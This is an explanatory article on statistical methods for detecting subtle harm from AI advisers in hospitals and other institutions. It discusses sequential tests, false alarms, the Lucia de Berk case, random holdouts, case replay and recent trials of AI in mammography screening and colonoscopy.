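Since about 2020, statisticians have developed a broader family of tests that let people check the data any number of times and stop for any reason. Most use e-values, which are numbers that are never negative and average at most 1 if there is no harm. The factors in Wald's test have this property. With a 10% risk of death, a death multiplies the result by 1.818 and a survival by 0.909, so the average factor is 0.1 × 1.818 + 0.9 × 0.909 = 1.

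The method works like a series of fair bets. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long he plays. So if a hospital starts at 1, multiplies by the factor for each patient and sounds an alarm at 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the hospital checks after every patient, stops early or continues longer than planned.

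A confidence sequence lets analysts check an estimate as often as they like. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned look. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends such methods for decision systems whose true results arrive late, as loan defaults do. The methods can still count an outcome only once it has arrived.

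E-values also suit audits in which the results so far determine which cases the auditor tests next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses them for this purpose. Ordinary p-values can be badly misleading in such audits, because the auditor is searching where problems seem likely.

A test that limits false alarms to 5% over an unlimited period is slow to detect harm that begins late, because its e-value, like the simple running sum, shrinks while the product is harmless. Researchers address this by starting new tests at regular intervals and combining them into an e-detector. Like a CUSUM, an e-detector controls the average time between false alarms, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee.

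Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applied several such tests to models that predict which US homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and a model's predictions will be too low even if it still ranks borrowers correctly. Xu's main test therefore takes the number of early repayments each month as given and checks only whether the model gave higher scores to the borrowers who repaid early. On data from 2016 to 2025, the test never reached the alarm threshold of 20, either for a model Xu retrained every year or for one left unchanged since 2015. A separate test of the overall number crossed its threshold for both models in January 2018.

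A third test, which restarts every month, signalled in April 2018 that the unchanged model's scores had become less closely related to repayment. The test is formally guaranteed only to average at least 20 months between false alarms. But in Xu's simulations, the chance of any false alarm for that model over the 116 months was only about 2%, so the signal was probably real.

Xu's main test would be the wrong choice for subtle harm because it would take the number of deaths as given. If an AI adviser raised every patient's odds of death by the same proportion, more patients would die, but the same kinds of patient would still be most at risk, so the number of deaths would be the only evidence of harm. The test of the overall number would use that evidence, but it would also react to a bad flu season, just as it can react to a fall in interest rates.

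Other methods monitor the AI system's data and errors. *WATCH* (2025) proposes tests meant to show when a model needs updating because conditions have changed, and gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Like other checks on a model's data and accuracy, these tests do not measure what happens to patients.

All these guarantees depend on assumptions that real data often violate. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), e-detectors run on real forecasts raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. Choosing a different detector did not help, because the data violated the tests' assumptions. The paper recommends reporting how often a method raises alarms on data with no known problem, as Schuemie and colleagues did for the flu vaccine.

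When the harm is subtle, a small error in the base rate is enough to invalidate the limit on false alarms. Suppose a hospital tests for a rise in bad outcomes from 10% to 10.5%. Its AI is harmless, but its patients are sicker than the risk model predicts, so 10.5% of them would have bad outcomes anyway. The e-value would reach the alarm threshold of 20 after about 22,000 cases on average. With continued monitoring, a false alarm would be almost certain, although the threshold is meant to keep the chance of one to at most 5%.

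In the forecasting study, the damage came from the automatic response to the alarms, so the paper also calls for responses that can do only limited harm when an alarm is wrong. A hospital, for example, could investigate the cause before switching the AI off, unless the apparent harm is large enough to justify stopping at once.

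## How can one tell whether the AI caused an excess of bad outcomes?

Suppose regulators monitor 10,000 hospitals, courts, banks and other places that use AI advisers, and the AI does harm in 10 of them. The monitoring detects 80% of the 10 harmful systems and raises a false alarm for 1% of the others. That gives 8 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 7% of the alarms are true.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

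odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (chance of an alarm if the AI is harmful / chance of an alarm if it is harmless)

If the AI does harm in 10 of 10,000 places, the odds of harm before an alarm are 10 to 9,990. An alarm is 80 times as likely where the AI does harm (80% against 1%), so the odds after an alarm are 800 to 9,990, or about 1 to 12.5. If the AI did harm in 1,000 of the 10,000 places instead, the same monitoring would raise about 800 true alarms and 90 false ones, so about 90% of the alarms would be true. Nobody knows how common harmful AI advisers are, so we can't say how far to trust an alarm on its own.

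Testing again on new cases can rule out many false alarms. If the second test has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, it will confirm about six of the eight true alarms and one of the 100 false ones, so 86% of the confirmed alarms will be true. But many false alarms have a lasting cause, such as sicker patients, and a second test of the same kind will repeat the mistake. Investigators therefore have to find out what produced the excess.

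### The conviction of Lucia de Berk

In 2001, a child died suddenly in the care of Lucia de Berk, a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. Officials looked for other deaths and resuscitations during her shifts, there and at the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked earlier. Henk Elffers, a criminologist with a degree in mathematics, told the court that the chance of her being present at so many incidents by coincidence was 1 in 342 million. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, give the data he used. The last row here follows from his method:

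| | Children's hospital | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents during her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of at least that many | 1 in 335,000 | 1 in 73 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers assumed that incidents were equally likely on every shift. The chance that all eight incidents at the children's hospital would fall on her 142 shifts is then about 1 in 9 million. He multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them might have come under suspicion. He then multiplied the results for the three wards together.

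The last step, multiplying the chances, is wrong. For a nurse with an average record, the chance of seeing at least as many incidents as she did is roughly one in two on each ward. Multiplying these chances for 20 wards gives about one in a million, although nothing unusual has happened. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) makes this argument and mentions a standard way of combining such results. Applied to Elffers's three figures, that method gives about 1 in 1.6 million.

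Elffers also tested the suspicion on the data that had given rise to it. To allow for this, he multiplied the probability by 27, the number of nurses he counted, but Meester and colleagues point out that he could equally have counted every nurse in the Netherlands. They compare the case to a lottery, in which any particular winner was very unlikely to win but somebody had to. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) write that a coincidence with a chance of 1 in 10 million will probably happen to some medical professional somewhere.

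Nor are all nurses equally likely to see incidents. They work different shifts with different patients, and some call a doctor sooner than others, which is how an event comes to count as an incident. Gill and colleagues assumed that the underlying rates follow an exponential distribution. In that case:

chance of at least k incidents = [m/(1 + m)]ᵏ

Here m is the average number of incidents for a nurse who works the same number of shifts. For de Berk's 201 shifts, m was 201 × 27/1,734, or 3.13, and the chance of at least 14 incidents was 1 in 49. This assumes that incident rates differ greatly between nurses. For any two nurses, there is a two-thirds chance that one has at least twice the other's rate. If the rates varied half as much, the chance of at least 14 incidents would be about 1 in 700. Nobody had measured the variation, so neither figure is reliable, but both are far higher than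 1 in 342 million.

The data were also poor. Investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts and relied partly on the memory of witnesses who knew she was the suspect. The figure of 1 in 9 million holds only if there were no incidents during the 887 shifts at the children's hospital when she was absent. If the witnesses had forgotten one incident, the chance would be 1 in 1.1 million, with four it would be 1 in 30,000, and with eight it would be 1 in 1,900. The hospital's director also failed to tell investigators that the ward had had more incidents two years earlier, when it had a different name.

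Even a correct calculation would not have given the probability that de Berk was innocent. Suppose one nurse in a million murders patients, and a cluster of deaths is a million times as likely around a murderer as around an innocent nurse. By Bayes' rule, a nurse with such a cluster is as likely to be innocent as to be a murderer. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent as the probability that the accused is innocent given the evidence.

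A court convicted de Berk in 2003, and an appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders in 2004. The appeal judges said they had not relied on statistics, but they held that once the prosecution had proved one or two murders, her presence at the other deaths was too improbable to be chance. At a retrial in 2010, new medical evidence undermined the claim of poisoning, and the court acquitted her.

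Green and colleagues suggest two innocent reasons for the cluster. De Berk was a conscientious nurse who may have noticed emergencies sooner than her colleagues. The hospital had also begun moving babies with genetic defects from intensive care to her ward at about the time she qualified for harder tasks. Gill, Fenton and colleagues report in *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) that the judges at the retrial blamed medical errors for shortening patients' lives. If the judges were right, the focus on De Berk had drawn attention away from those errors.

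### What the Royal Statistical Society report recommends

Green and colleagues warn investigators not to treat misconduct and coincidence as the only two explanations, because evidence against coincidence will then look like proof of misconduct. They recommend that a panel of experts independent of both the suspect and the hospital list every plausible cause. Managers may find it easier to blame one employee than their own staffing cuts. Likewise, a hospital that has bought an AI system and the system's developer may each prefer to blame the other.

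The report also recommends blinding, or keeping experts from learning facts they do not need and that could influence them. In its example, a ward has 1,000 patients a year, and yearly deaths rise from 100 to 200 after a new nurse arrives, for reasons unrelated to her. Unbiased experts would call 10% of the deaths suspicious in both years, so the number would rise from 10 to 20. But suppose that experts who know when she was there call only 5% of the deaths before her arrival suspicious, and 15% of the deaths after it. They would count 5 suspicious deaths before she arrived and 30 after, so the relative risk would appear to be 6 instead of 2.

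An investigation at Alder Hey Children's Hospital in Liverpool shows the value of looking for other causes. In 1993, five children with cystic fibrosis needed surgery there for a rare bowel obstruction. Their doctors noticed that all five had switched to high-strength enzyme capsules 12 to 15 months earlier. Researchers then compared 14 patients who had the condition with 56 who did not. Treatment at Liverpool was associated with roughly double the risk. The association was statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for the capsules.

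### One hospital's complications and five doctors' patients

In a study of five Massachusetts hospitals, the DELTA software that flagged the Mynx also flagged Perclose, another device for closing arteries. *The Data Extraction and Longitudinal Trend Analysis Network Study* (Kumar, Matheny and colleagues, 2015) describes 24 safety analyses covering 23,805 procedures. Two of the analyses produced alerts, both for Perclose. Patients who received Perclose had 4.14 times the risk of minor vascular complications and 2.06 times the risk of any vascular complication, compared with matched patients who received other devices.

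Most of the excess came from one hospital. If five hospitals treat equal numbers of patients, and four have a 1% complication rate with every device, a 6% rate with Perclose at the fifth would double the overall rate for Perclose. A faulty device should cause extra complications wherever doctors use it. An excess at one hospital suggests a local cause, such as poor technique or staff who record minor bruises that other hospitals ignore. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with other methods of risk adjustment, so recorded differences between patients are unlikely to explain it. Chance is harder to rule out, because the p-value for all complications was 0.01 and a Bonferroni correction for 24 analyses would require about 0.002.

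*Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) describes a pilot test of monitoring family doctors after the Shipman case. The pilot covered 1,009 doctors and raised 12 alarms, one of them for Shipman. So 8% of the alarms were true, close to the 7% in the example of the AI advisers. The share would be lower in most groups of that size, because few include a murderer.

*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) followed up five of the other 11 doctors. In the years that triggered the alarms, 257 of their patients died, about 110 more than expected for the patients' age and sex. The doctors with the highest death rates also had the largest share of deaths in nursing homes. One doctor, who worked alone as Shipman had, fit this pattern less clearly. Only 10% of that doctor's patients who died were in nursing homes, below the county average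 of 22%, but another 54% were in residential homes.

Two experienced doctors also read the records of 153 patients whose deaths the five had certified. For 39 of them, neither reviewer would have been confident enough to sign the certificate, but the investigators found that this was because the files contained too little information. They concluded that care homes were the most likely explanation for the excess deaths.

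That conclusion is plausible, but it could also hide harm. As Billett and colleagues acknowledge, care in nursing homes can be poor, and nobody knew how many deaths to expect there. An AI adviser used mainly in nursing homes could cause extra deaths that investigators would attribute to the patients' frailty. To find out, they would have to compare its patients with residents of similar homes that did not use it.

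Investigating five doctors cost several thousand pounds in total. At that rate, following up the roughly 290 false alarms that such monitoring might raise across England and Wales would cost perhaps a few hundred thousand pounds.

### How to investigate an alarm about AI

Spiegelhalter and Best recommend treating alarms as a screening tool and investigating them in cautious stages. For an AI adviser, the first stage is to check the data. A hospital that starts using national death records will learn of patients who died after going home, and its death rate will seem to rise. If the hospital adopted the AI in the same month, the AI will appear to be the cause. Investigators should compare the date of the increase with the dates of changes in software, record-keeping and diagnostic codes, and check a sample of the deaths against the original files.

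Next, investigators should look for a local cause by breaking down the results by hospital, department and time of day. Suppose deaths have risen in one of ten hospitals that use the same AI in the same way. Staff shortages or a change in patients there are more likely causes than the AI's general advice. But the AI may still be involved, for example if that hospital's software displays doses in the wrong unit. Comparison with hospitals that don't use the AI also helps rule out wider causes, such as a bad flu season, which would raise death rates there too.

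Experts can then review individual cases without knowing which ones involved the AI. This takes work, because someone has to remove every mention of the AI from the files and mix them with files of similar patients treated without it. Billett and colleagues did not hide the doctors' identities from their reviewers because removing every mention of the doctors' names from the notes was impractical.

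Blinded review can expose an obvious fault but is poor at detecting subtle harm. In the earlier example of 105 deaths, reviewers would criticise the handling of 60% of the five the AI caused and 30% of all others. That works out to 31.4% of deaths with the AI, compared with 30% without it. Detecting that difference would take about 16,000 deaths in each group, while detecting the excess by counting deaths would take about 6,000.

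The hospital can also return to the old version of the AI, or switch it off, and see whether the excess disappears. This works well for large harms, but to detect a rise in bad outcomes from 10% to 10.5%, the hospital would again need tens of thousands of cases both before and after the change.

If a hospital changes its AI after an alarm about deaths, a later fall in deaths may be misleading, because alarms tend to come after unlucky periods. A hospital with 1,000 patients a quarter and a 10% death rate will occasionally have 120 deaths instead of 100 by chance. The next quarter will probably be close to normal whether or not the hospital changes the AI. To avoid this mistake, the hospital could return to the old version for a randomly chosen half of its patients and compare death rates between the two halves.

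### Replaying the same cases

Investigators can give the same patient's records to two versions of an AI adviser and compare the advice. Differences between patients cannot explain a difference in the advice, because both versions receive the same records. This is a great advantage over testing drugs, because a patient who has taken one medicine cannot go back to the day of treatment and try another.

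Replay can reveal a change in advice with very few cases. Suppose investigators rerun 200 cases. The old version recommends sending 100 patients home, and the new one recommends sending home the same 100 and 20 more. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance that all 20 would go the same way is about 1 in 500,000. In the earlier example, a shift of this size meant 100 extra discharges per 1,000 patients, which caused five extra deaths. Detecting those deaths directly would take 57,700 cases in each group.

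Replay works only if the hospital stored the exact information the AI received, including any documents it looked up, and still has access to the old version. If the system's answers vary at random, investigators should run each case several times. Comparing two versions cannot reveal a flaw that both share. A hospital can prepare for this by recording what doctors decide without the AI. One way is to run the AI in shadow mode, where it gives advice that nobody acts on. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a guide to AI governance, recommends doing this before live use.

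The main limitation of replay is that it cannot show how people would have acted on different advice. An extra 100 discharge recommendations from the new version might lead to five more deaths if doctors follow all of them, but only two if they follow 40. Some doctors might also become suspicious of the AI and ignore its good advice too. In a long conversation, a different answer would lead the user to ask a different question, so the recording is reliable only up to the first reply that changes.

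### Random holdouts

To learn how a change in advice affects people, an institution has to try both kinds of advice on similar groups. It can do this with a random holdout, which keeps a randomly chosen set of cases off the AI or on its old version. Random choice makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has recorded, which matching on recorded traits cannot ensure.

Institutions usually want a small holdout, the group handled without the AI, but this increases the total number of cases needed. With equal groups, detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5% takes about 115,000 cases in total. With a 10% holdout, it takes about 320,000, including 32,000 in the holdout. Doctors may also pick up habits from the AI and apply them to holdout patients. If those patients suffer half the added harm as a result, the difference between the groups halves and the number of cases needed quadruples.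 Assigning whole hospitals instead of individual patients limits this spread but requires more patients, because patients at the same hospital resemble one another.

Some may object that a holdout is unethical because it withholds a tool that may help people. If the AI reduced the death rate from 10% to 9.5%, using it for the 32,000 patients in the holdout would have prevented about 160 deaths. Defenders of the holdout can reply that nobody yet knows whether the AI helps. If it instead raised the death rate to 10.5%, about 1,440 extra patients would die among the 288,000 who received its advice, and without a comparison group the hospital might never find out. Doctors similarly gave corticosteroids for head injury for decades before learning that the drugs increased deaths.

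This reply weakens as evidence of benefit grows. Once an AI has clearly proved useful, it is easier to justify a holdout that keeps some patients on the previous version while others receive an update, because nobody goes without help. An independent committee could follow the results with a sequential test and end the comparison as soon as either version proved better.

Holdouts can also help future patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses performative prediction, in which people act on a prediction and so change the outcome. If a model flags high-risk patients and doctors save them, the records will make those patients look low-risk. Retraining the model on these records may teach it to stop flagging such patients. Records from a holdout avoid this problem because the model did not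 influence the treatment.

### Staggered introduction

If a permanent holdout is unacceptable, hospitals can introduce the AI in stages, in random order. With 12 hospitals, for example, three could start each quarter. The hospitals still waiting serve as the comparison group, and after a year all 12 have the AI. This is easiest to justify when the developer cannot install the system everywhere at once, since some hospitals would have to wait anyway.

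The analysis compares changes over time:

effect of the AI = change in hospitals that started − change in hospitals still waiting

If deaths rise from 10% to 11% in the hospitals that have started using the AI and from 10% to 10.5% in those still waiting, the estimated effect is an increase of half a percentage point. A before-and-after comparison of only the hospitals that have started would have given an estimate twice as large. The order in which hospitals start must be random because those that volunteer to go first may differ from the rest. For instance, they may have more staff or be changing other procedures at the same time.

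With only 12 hospitals, a local event such as an outbreak of infection can distort the result, and an effect of half a point would probably be too small to detect. A larger programme would reduce both problems, but it would still lose its comparison group when the last hospital started using the AI. Researchers could not then detect harm from a later update unless the hospitals also introduced each update in stages.

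## How could AI used in hospitals be monitored for harm to patients?

A hospital can monitor the data that go into an AI system, the accuracy of its outputs, and what happens to the patients. Checks on data and accuracy are quick, but they usually compare the system with its own past. They won't detect a system that has been slightly harmful since its first day in use, because nothing has changed. Comparing patients treated with and without the AI can reveal such harm, but takes much longer.

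### What checks on data and accuracy miss

Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal statistical tests, some for changes in the data and others for a loss of accuracy. The mix of patients can change, for example when a hospital starts admitting older people (covariate shift). A disease can become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons (label shift). The same symptoms and test results may also start to predict a different outcome, for example after doctors adopt a new treatment (concept drift).

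A test for covariate shift compares patients' records from two periods. It needs no information on outcomes, so a hospital can run it every day. Simple checks like this can expose technical faults. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a breast-screening site where a routine software upgrade to the X-ray equipment changed the contrast of the images. The AI then flagged nearly half of all scans, three times as many as before, until someone recalibrated it.

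A test for covariate shift cannot detect concept drift, which is a change in the link between patients' records and their outcomes. If a new drug makes a dangerous infection easy to cure, patients will arrive with the same symptoms as before, but the AI will overestimate their risk of death. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes this link has stayed the same, which hospitals can rarely verify. The test can also flag changes that don't matter. With a million records from each period, a rise in patients' average age from 62.0 to 62.1 would be statistically significant.

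Dolin and colleagues propose a test that raises an alarm only if an AI's accuracy has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance. Suppose an AI was right in 90% of cases at first, and the hospital will tolerate a drop to 88%. If accuracy has really dropped to 85%, staff need to check about 800 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 88%. Someone has to establish the right answer for each case, which can take a specialist's time or months of waiting, and sometimes nobody finds out.

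Even a perfect measurement of an AI's accuracy would not show whether it helps, because that depends on how well doctors do with the AI compared with how well they do without it. Suppose that of 100 patients with bleeding in the brain, doctors working alone find 92 and the AI finds 90. If the doctors come to trust the AI and stop looking carefully themselves, they will miss ten patients instead of eight, even though the AI is as accurate as its developer promised. But an AI that finds only 50 of the 100 could save lives if those 50 included the eight that doctors miss.

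Some monitoring systems also track how often doctors agree with the AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system that does this and also checks data and predictions across hospitals, without needing to know the right answers. The system's developers have tried it only in a simulation with two sites and have not studied its effects on patients. In the bleeds example, agreement would rise as the doctors stopped thinking for themselves, so a hospital could mistake the cause of the harm for a good sign.

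Counting patient outcomes avoids these problems but is slow. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a "canary". For instance, a hospital could check how well a model that predicts 30-day survival predicts survival at five days. It could also compare five-day deaths with and without the AI, but early outcomes are usually rarer, so this takes more patients. If 10% of patients die within 30 days and 3% within five, detecting a 5% relative increase takes about 208,000 patients per group for five-day deaths and 57,700 for 30-day deaths. The hospital would also miss deaths in the second week among patients sent home too soon because of the AI.

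### How treatment distorts measured accuracy

If a warning system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, its precision (the share of its warnings that are correct) is 40%. If doctors treat all 100 and the treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of those 40, only the other 20 deteriorate, so the system's precision appears to be 20% even though the system hasn't changed. A hospital that relied on this figure might switch off a system that was helping to prevent deterioration in 20 of every 100 patients it flagged.

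The error can also make worse care look like an improvement. If staff tire of the alarms and start ignoring half of them at random, treatment will save 10 patients instead of 20. Thirty flagged patients will then deteriorate, so the apparent precision will rise from 20% to 30%.

Analysts can try to correct for treatment by looking only at patients who did not receive it. This works if doctors choose whom to treat at random, but they usually treat the sickest. Suppose the 100 flagged patients are as follows:

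| | Flagged | Would deteriorate if untreated | Left untreated | Deteriorate among the untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 50 | 30 (60%) | 10 | 6 |
| Normal blood pressure | 50 | 10 (20%) | 40 | 8 |

Of the 50 untreated patients, 14 (28%) deteriorate. This is well below the true rate of 40% because most of the untreated patients had normal blood pressure. Reweighting corrects for this by applying the 60% rate to all 50 patients with low blood pressure and the 20% rate to all 50 with normal blood pressure. This gives 30 + 10 = 40 patients out of 100, which matches the true rate.

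Reweighting has the same weaknesses as matching. The records don't show how ill a patient looked. If doctors also used that to decide whom to treat, the untreated patients in each row would be healthier than the treated ones, and the estimate would again be too low. The 60% also comes from only ten people, and if doctors treated everyone with low blood pressure, there would be no untreated patients among them to estimate it from.

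If trials have shown how well the treatment works, analysts can instead add back the deteriorations it prevented. If every patient receives a treatment that prevents half of all deteriorations, and 20 patients still deteriorate, analysts would estimate that 20/(1 − 0.5) = 40 would have deteriorated without it. This assumes the treatment works as well in the hospital as in the trials. If it prevented only 40% of deteriorations there, the correct estimate would be 20/(1 − 0.4), or about 33.

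Counting a warning as correct if the patient either deteriorated or needed treatment is unreliable when the warning itself prompts the treatment, because nearly every warning will then count as correct. Analysts can also accept that the measured precision is wrong and watch only for changes in it. That is reasonable as long as doctors respond to the warnings in the same way throughout, but their trust in a system often changes over time.

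A random holdout, in which the hospital withholds warnings for a random group of patients, needs none of these assumptions. If doctors treated none of the patients in that group whom the system would have flagged, 40% of those patients would deteriorate. In practice, doctors would notice and treat some of them anyway, so even the holdout would understate the system's precision. But comparing outcomes with and without warnings would correctly show how much the warnings helped, without any correction for treatment, because the treatment that follows a warning is part of the AI's effect.

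### A trial of 106,000 women

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Sweden that measured what happened to patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every scan in the group without AI. In the other group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible cancers.

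The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some are cancers that the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The relative risk was 0.88, a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial cannot show whether the AI made interval cancers rarer or more common. There were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, and chance often produces a gap of 11. By the sample size formula, detecting a real 12% reduction would take about 590,000 women per group, eleven times as many as the trial had.

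The researchers chose the easier task of showing that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. They succeeded, since the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. This result is useful because the AI also reduced the radiologists' workload. But the data are also consistent with a 5% or 10% increase, and detecting a 5% increase would require a trial with about 3.6 million women per group.

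The accuracy results were clearer. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. However, sensitivity can improve even if screening misses just as many cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from having fewer interval cancers.

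Finding more cancers may well save lives, because early treatment is often more effective. But screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused symptoms, and treating those harms women without helping them. The trial's accuracy figures cannot show how many of the additional cancers were of this kind.

The software has also changed. The trial used version 1.7, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, which compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which appear after a screening and before the next one, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version. So the update improved the software's scores only on cancers that radiologists already catch.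 The trial's results came out three years after the last woman had joined, and a hospital that installs the newer version cannot assume those results still apply.

### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors who get used to this help find fewer growths when they work without it.

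Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021, in a trial that randomly switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a statistically significant drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

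Every colonoscopy in the first group took place before every one in the second, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall, even though the days were chosen at random. One important change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its national bowel-screening programme. The centres used the freed appointments to treat more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI.

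Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search for growths. Hurried doctors would find fewer growths. But because the centres had stopped doing screening examinations, the doctors' total workload may have risen little or not at all.

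A more serious objection seems to be that the patients changed, since people from the waiting list may have had fewer growths to find. The result hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Age alone could not explain the drop in detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by nearly 30 percentage points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the groups could have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Zhou also thinks some confounding of this kind is likely.

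The study's results for colonoscopies with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they had found without AI a few months earlier. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about a fifth, so the rate with AI should have been about 34% if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed. The doctors' skills may have declined so much that AI could not make up for it. But if the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI.

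Part of the fall may also have been regression to the mean, since the largest drop, from 39.7% to about 28%, was at the centre with the highest starting rate. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, along with most of the other objections, and call for randomised studies. Other evidence points away from deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a later study by Okumura and colleagues, treats that study's findings as reassuring.

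A fairer test would have included centres that never adopted AI. The suspension of screening was national, so any fall in detection it caused would have appeared at those centres too.

If the deskilling is real, comparing patients with and without AI at the same hospital can be misleading. After the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it, so it appeared to help. But both rates were lower than the rate before the AI was introduced. An AI looks better in this kind of comparison the more it weakens doctors' own skills. A hospital can guard against this by also comparing its results with those of hospitals that do not use the AI.

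Even a reliable fall in detection would be only indirect evidence of harm. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) per patient did not change. Registries sometimes use even less direct measures. According to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Norway's registry counts colonoscopies that find a polyp of at least 5 mm as a stand-in for the adenoma rate, itself a stand-in for later cancers. Zhou reports that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on AI-assisted colonoscopy in 2025 because the evidence on cancers and deaths was too uncertain.

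### What hospitals and regulators do now

Few AI devices have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026) searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Three is very few, even though not every device needs such a study. About three-quarters of the FDA's authorised AI devices are for radiology, according to Stanford HAI, and software that merely sharpens an image is unlikely to affect death rates measurably.

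According to IHI, a US health-care improvement organisation, measuring an AI's effect on deaths or readmissions takes a great deal of time, data and expertise, and most health systems lack the staff and money to do it comprehensively.

The most practical of the recent efforts is the March 2026 guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, which advises hospital departments to keep a list of their AI systems and software versions, audit the AI's findings, and track how often radiologists disagree with it. In the college's example, a rise in disagreement about collapsed lungs from 3% to 8% over two audits would prompt a review. By the sample size formula, about 320 cases per audit are enough to detect a change that large.

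Hospitals can also learn from running two software versions on the same scans. In an example from the guidance, the old and new versions of a program that measures growths in the lung gave different counts in 80% of cases. For about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change their follow-up care.

A department that followed this guidance would catch many faults, but probably not subtle harm, because disagreement would stay low if radiologists accepted slightly worse advice from the AI. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests checking the AI against patients' final outcomes where possible, but mainly to see whether its findings were correct. The guidance does not include comparing those outcomes with the outcomes of patients treated without the AI. The list of software versions could still help anyone who later makes that comparison, because it shows which patients each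 version affected.

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on AI that produces text or images. The paper proposes no rules, and the FDA accepted comments on it until 19 October. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, warns that formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance came years later. Such rules would have little to cover yet because, according to MedTech Dive, no device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

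*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists three ways manufacturers could monitor an AI after release: rerunning standard tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for declining performance. None of these would reliably catch subtle harm. Standard tests measure the AI without the doctors who use it, and clinicians reviewing a sample will find nothing wrong if each piece of advice is defensible.

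The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. That would be a good trade if the monitoring could find the harms that a pre-approval trial would have found. But with the methods in the paper, a small increase in deaths could go undetected both before and after approval. Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the trade, because it has been reluctant to do so for other devices.

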